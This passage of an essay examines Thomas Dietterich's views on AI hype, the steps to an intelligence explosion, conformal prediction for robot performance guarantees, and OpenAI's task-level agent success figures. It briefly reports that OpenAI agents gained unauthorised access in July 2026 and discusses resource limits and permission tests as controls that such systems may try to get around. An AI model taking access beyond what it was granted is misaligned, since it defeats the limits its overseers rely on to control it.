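|---|---|---|
| Experiment on the world | Feasible | Largely met in AI research, less so elsewhere |
| Discover new structure | Uncertain, but few researchers thought they had reached the limit | Partly met |
| Design new computing methods | Feasible, but rarely attempted | Partly met, and now a major use of AI |
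| Give successors autonomy and resources | No known example | Met only in small ways |

The first step is easier in AI research than in biology because most of the experiments consist of running software, and OpenAI's own measurements show agents completing some research tasks unaided. For the second step, AI now proves new theorems, one of the hard problems Dietterich listed. It is less certain that AI can keep finding shortcuts that improve AI itself, because a laboratory's faster progress could also come from having AI write routine code. Progress on the third step has weakened his proposal for a rule against using AI to design algorithms, which would have affected very few people in 2015 but would now restrict much of what the leading companies do.

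That makes the fourth step more important. People give AI agents a little autonomy by letting them start other agents and hand them part of a job, but people still decide which models to train and how much computing power to use. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow down before letting a misaligned AI researcher improve its successors. They think an explosion is much more likely than Dietterich did, but they would intervene at the same point.

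Dietterich's claim that limits are easy to enforce has held up least well. In July 2026 OpenAI agents gained access they had not been given. They did not design more capable successors, so the fourth step remained unmet. But limits on resources now have to hold against systems that can look for ways around them. The same month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "We are now, like, in the singularity", using a popular name for runaway machine progress. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, argued that he was wrong. By Dietterich's account, Altman would have needed to show that AI systems were freeing and equipping their own successors, generation after generation.

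### What people now call superintelligence

Researchers still use the word "superintelligence" in its technical sense. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), by a group mostly from Google DeepMind, discusses the path from human-level AI to artificial superintelligence.

Three months later the word acquired a much broader official meaning. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an executive order, signed on September 29, that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" as the government's name for all AI. Croxton (2026) had pointed out a week earlier, in *'Super Intelligence'*, that this was already a technical term. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.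 Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions did not change for the time being.

Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, would like people to use the word less. Cerf (2026) asked him in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the French newspaper Libération, whether the concept was absurd. Jordan answered, "Not absurd, but let's say it's a science-fiction term." He sees no harm in people discussing it as science fiction, but thinks it does great damage when it dominates public debate. He also rejected an argument he attributed to Geoffrey Hinton, that many copies of an artificial brain could combine what they learn and so improve exponentially, saying that none of its steps was credible. Bengio had relied on a similar argument about copies and cited research in which separate computers already pool their learning in this way, but that research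 doesn't support the claim of exponential improvement.

Dietterich and Jordan view the word differently. When Dietterich spoke of science fiction in 2015, he meant particular stories, such as those about self-aware machines that try to exterminate people or a devious machine that persuades people to give it more resources. The White House's usage fails Dietterich's test for a different reason. If an agency calls its new spam filter "Super Intelligence", a listener can predict no more about it than if the agency had called it AI.

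## AI hype and stating what a system can do

Dietterich was worried about hype long before the White House renamed AI. In the December 2018 thread defending words such as "learn", he agreed with Leetaru that people had to fight the hype about deep learning. He connected the hype with the shallow knowledge of the networks of the time, which made them brittle. A brittle system does well on cases like those it trained on but can fail on others that a person would find just as easy. Such a failure is a nuisance if the program sorts photographs, but it can kill someone if the program drives a car. Hype adds to the danger because buyers who overestimate a system will use it where its mistakes can do serious harm.

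*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) also links overestimating AI to exposing the public to harm. It adds that hype can narrow research and lead to bad policy, and treats researchers as a major source of the problem.

In the 2019 podcast about understanding, Dietterich and his host at TWIML discussed the "hype engine" that surrounds even the most minor advances. But he seems to have said little in public about particular newspapers or companies. His later warnings are mostly advice to users. In *The Many Flavors of Artificial Intelligence & Understanding Large Language Models*, a talk he gave in Chicago in September 2025, he told a general audience "Never Trust an LLM Output". His practical advice was milder. He recommended that, for anything important, users check the pages that the system links to.

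He also warned the audience against treating an AI system as human, because people then expect ethical behaviour and social intelligence from it. He is happy to say that a robot knows where the keys are, but that is a prediction about one kind of behaviour. A listener who also expects kindness from the robot has no evidence for it.

Dietterich spent most of the first part of his talk going through uses of AI one at a time, including tax software, airline scheduling, translation and protein folding. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that grouping such different things under one name is part of the marketing, because it suggests that a single technology can do them all. Dietterich keeps the name, but by listing the uses separately he makes his audience less likely to assume that success at one, such as protein folding, carries over to another, such as tax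 software.

### Claims that don't go far enough

Dietterich also objects when people claim too little. In January 2018 Gary Marcus published a critique of deep learning that listed ten problems, including its need for large amounts of data and its inability to extrapolate. According to Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), Dietterich replied a day later with at least ten tweets and called the critique a "disappointing article". He thought Marcus had minimised what deep learning had achieved. His example was machine translation, in which a network encodes a sentence in memory and then generates it in another language. He said this worked better than anything produced by the older approach to AI, which used hand-written symbols and rules. Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI research, agreed.

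In another thread that month, Dietterich warned against reading too much into a paper on image-recognition networks. Demonstrating that a network fails in one way is not enough to show that it has learned nothing useful.

Understating what a system can do also causes harm. A clinic whose patients speak twenty languages would lose a helpful tool if its managers believed that deep learning had achieved little. In his reply to Marcus, Dietterich named a task and said what the new method was better than, which made his claim easy to check. Marcus was right about some of deep learning's weaknesses, though, and a few years later Dietterich was giving talks about similar ones.

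### What he thought language models lacked

In December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Dietterich listed some abilities to look for in an AI system: a model of the world, a model of itself and models of other people. These are easier to test than "general intelligence". For example, one can tell an AI office assistant that a colleague missed Monday's meeting, where the budget changed, and ask what the colleague still believes about the budget. An assistant with a model of itself should be able to predict which questions it will get wrong.

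Dietterich had already tried grading abilities separately in *Some Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2021). He assessed how well people and AI together could do what high-reliability organisations do, meaning those that rarely have serious accidents. He gave a C for detecting anomalies and near misses, and a D each for explaining anomalies and improvising solutions. The grades are out of date, but they showed readers where to be careful.

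Dietterich's main criticism of language models comes from a talk he gave many times. *Talks by Thomas G. Dietterich* lists versions from July 2023 to June 2024. In the last of these, he called the models the first broadly knowledgeable AI systems, then explained why they made things up. His example was a table of four executives, three of whom work in California and one in Oregon. If someone asks where Karen Lynch works, and she isn't in the table, a database will return "unknown", while a statistical model of the database will give a 75% probability that she works in California, because three of the four people in the table do. The correct answer was Rhode Island. Dietterich thought that language models behaved like the statistical model, and that people needed the database.

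The same tendency could lead to a wrong answer when the question was unusual. In 2024 Dietterich asked ChatGPT how many grazing animals lived in South America before Columbus, and it estimated the number of people instead. He suspected this was because people ask about the human population much more often.

His remedy was to build a system from separate modules, keeping skill with language apart from knowledge of facts. The system would store facts in a knowledge graph, a network of linked statements such as which company owns which television station. Someone could then correct a fact without retraining the model, and trace an answer to its source. Other modules would handle planning, reasoning and the memory of past events, and one would monitor the rest. He admitted that using a knowledge graph means assuming a single true account of the world, although people disagree and the evidence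 is often inconclusive. He suggested, among other things, supporting each statement with an argument from evidence.

His 2024 interviews cover many of the same topics. In January he discussed hallucination, meaning fluent but false answers, and ways to measure a model's uncertainty, according to TWIML's *AI Trends 2024* (2024). By October he was proposing to connect language models to formal reasoning systems, according to MLST's *The ChatGPT Paradox* (2024).

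In his slides from June 2024, Dietterich said that language models plan and reason poorly, which is out of date. He also complained that the industry was spending heavily on ways around these flaws instead of building a different kind of model. But one of the workarounds he described has done very well. Researchers had a language model propose a plan and a separate program check it and send corrections back. This greatly improved results on 50 planning problems that the model had previously failed. Computer-checked mathematics now also lets a model guess, as long as something reliable checks the result.

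### How long will breakfast take?

A model of its own competence would let a system tell its user what to expect before the user relies on it. Dietterich has researched one way to do this, conformal prediction, which uses past errors to calculate a bound that holds for new cases with a chosen probability. In June 2022 he explained it with the example of a robot that fetches breakfast, whose owner wants to know before sending it how long it will take. *Reinforcement Learning Prediction Intervals with Guaranteed Fidelity*, a November 2021 presentation by Dietterich and Hostetler, describes the general situation, in which a person asks an AI assistant "How will you behave?" and then decides whether to say "GO".

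Suppose the robot has fetched breakfast 99 times and the owner wants a time limit that it will meet with a probability of 90%. The method has three steps:

1. Record how long each of the 99 runs took.
2. Sort the times from shortest to longest.
3. Use the 90th shortest time as the limit for the next run.

If the 90th time is 14 minutes, the robot can promise breakfast within 14 minutes and be right nine times out of ten. To see why, add the new run to the old ones, which makes 100. If nothing sets the new run apart, it is equally likely to be the fastest, the slowest or anything in between. It beats the limit if it is among the fastest 90, and the chance of that is 90 in 100. (Ties can only raise the chance.) For $n$ past runs and an accepted failure rate of $\alpha$, the position to use in the sorted list is

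$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$.

The calculation requires no knowledge of how the robot works or how its times are distributed. For this reason, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) recommend the method for opaque models in high-risk settings such as medical diagnosis in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. The guarantee is also exact for a small number of runs, whereas many statistical guarantees are only approximate until there is a lot of data.

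A single time limit is the simplest statement of what a system can do. Dietterich and Hostetler (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories*, instead bound the system's behaviour throughout a run. They estimate a range for its future behaviour, then correct that range using the errors in such estimates on past runs. In *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (2022), Guyer and Dietterich let the user name a target, such as making breakfast within ten minutes, and estimate the chance that the robot will meet it.

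### When the guarantee fails

The 90% promise depends on the new run resembling the old ones. Statisticians call this requirement exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the order of the runs would not change their probabilities. If the owner moves to a bigger house where every trip takes three minutes longer, the robot will meet its 14-minute limit only on trips that would have taken 11 minutes or less in the old house. If 60 of the 99 runs were that fast, the promise will now hold only about 60% of the time, and the owner won't be able to tell this from the original calculation.

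Successive measurements often break the requirement too, because each depends on the one before. Dietterich and Hostetler largely avoid this by treating each whole run, from a freshly chosen starting point, as one data point. *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) adapts the method to data in which each value depends on the last. The adapted method still requires the rule linking one value to the next to stay the same, so it would not help with the move to a bigger house.

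The guarantee is also an average over all runs. If the robot meets its limit on 96% of weekdays but only 75% of weekend days, when the kitchen is full of people, the average over a week is

$$\frac{5 \times 96 + 2 \times 75}{7} = 90.$$

The promise is true, but someone who only eats breakfast at home on Sundays should not rely on it.

Rare disasters are even harder to cover, because the method needs more past runs to guarantee a lower failure rate. It needs at least 99 runs to guarantee that a new run will stay within a limit 99% of the time, and with only 99, the slowest run sets the limit. For a failure rate of one in a million, it needs 999,999. This is a serious weakness in the high-risk settings that worried Dietterich in 2018, because nobody can collect that many runs of, for example, a car crashing.

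Dietterich's work on detecting novelty, which he discussed on Eye on A.I. (2024), addresses part of the problem. A robot that detected it was in an unfamiliar house could suspend its performance guarantee until it had collected new data. But the detector will sometimes make mistakes too, and someone has to measure how often.

### OpenAI's agents, task by task

In November 2026 OpenAI published a report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, whose figures are close to the kind of description Dietterich recommends. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

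These numbers tell a research manager much more than "automated researcher" would. They also show why an average is a poor guide for anyone whose work is different. Suppose two laboratories use the same agents for only these two jobs. The first gives them nine monitoring tasks for every coding task, and the second does the reverse. If the success rates stayed the same, the first laboratory would see

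$$0.9 \times 79 + 0.1 \times 25 = 73.6$$

per cent of its tasks completed, and the second only 30.4%. Both could truthfully describe their experience of the same system, and they would disagree about whether it was any good.

A manager would still need to know what happens when the agents fail. Somebody will notice if the code doesn't run, but if an agent misses a fault in a training run, the company may waste days of computing before anyone finds out. So the job with the higher success rate could be the riskier one to hand over. OpenAI also chose the tasks and sells the agents, though a company interested only in hype would hardly have drawn attention to the 25%.

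### What a list of tasks can miss

Someone who believes in general intelligence could object that such lists hide the most important fact about recent AI, that the same systems have improved at many things at once. A careful list of what deep learning could do in 2018 would have given readers little idea of what was coming. But people who use such lists can still measure broad progress. OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46% is a broad measure, and because it is tied to particular tasks and dates, people can argue about whether the tasks were a fair sample. This reply is weaker for tasks that nobody has thought to list. A forecaster has to say something about those, and guessing that a system will probably be good at most new things too may be better than saying nothing.

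Risks can also arise from a combination of abilities, as happened with the OpenAI agents that gained unauthorised access in July. An agent might pass separate tests of writing code, finding security holes and exchanging messages with other agents, but the results wouldn't show what it would do with all three abilities. Testers can test the combination by giving an agent a goal and a network connection and checking whether it stays within its permissions, but they can only test the combinations they imagine. For the rest, limits on what a system can reach are a better protection than any description of its competence, as Dietterich also advised in 2015.

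Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan raise a further difficulty in their November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks, where someone can check the answer, and on open-ended ones. Nobody can check whether a hospital's ten-year plan is good in the way they can check whether a proof is valid.

Dietterich's approach is hard to apply to open-ended tasks, which AI does less well. Conformal prediction needs a number for every past run, and it is harder to score a ten-year plan than to time a breakfast. So the most precise statements about AI will tend to describe the tasks it does best. Someone who reads a long list of these statements, all true, may get an exaggerated idea of how AI will do at everything else. An honest list would include the open-ended tasks, with a note that nobody knows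 how to measure them well.

### Is accuracy enough?

Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, argues that better descriptions of AI will not solve the problem of hype. In his view, hype is harmful, whether or not its claims are accurate, because it helps the AI industry gather power and resources and spread its products while the public has little say. He therefore recommends contestation, which means undermining the standing of the people who spread hype and organising to demand something different, instead of teaching the public how AI works.

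Green is right that a company could publish perfect figures and still have too much power, but people who want to resist a system usually need to know what it does. Nurses who object to a program that predicts which patients will deteriorate have a stronger case if they can show how often it misses such patients on their own ward.

Dietterich recently came closer to contestation by signing *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on November 18, 2026. The Center for AI Safety announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. The signatories say that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI that could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors while quietly weakening its safety pledges. Gary Marcus also signed, as did people who want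 AI to develop faster, including the entrepreneur known as Beff Jezos, according to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026).

Dietterich is not known to have commented on the statement, so one can only guess why he signed it. Signing it doesn't mean he now expects an intelligence explosion, since the text attributes that warning to Anthropic. He was, however, willing to endorse a verdict much blunter than his usual descriptions. "Not a safe AI company" doesn't specify which of Anthropic's systems would fail, or under what conditions, so it is harder to check than a claim that a company has weakened a pledge, which can be checked by comparing the old wording with the new.
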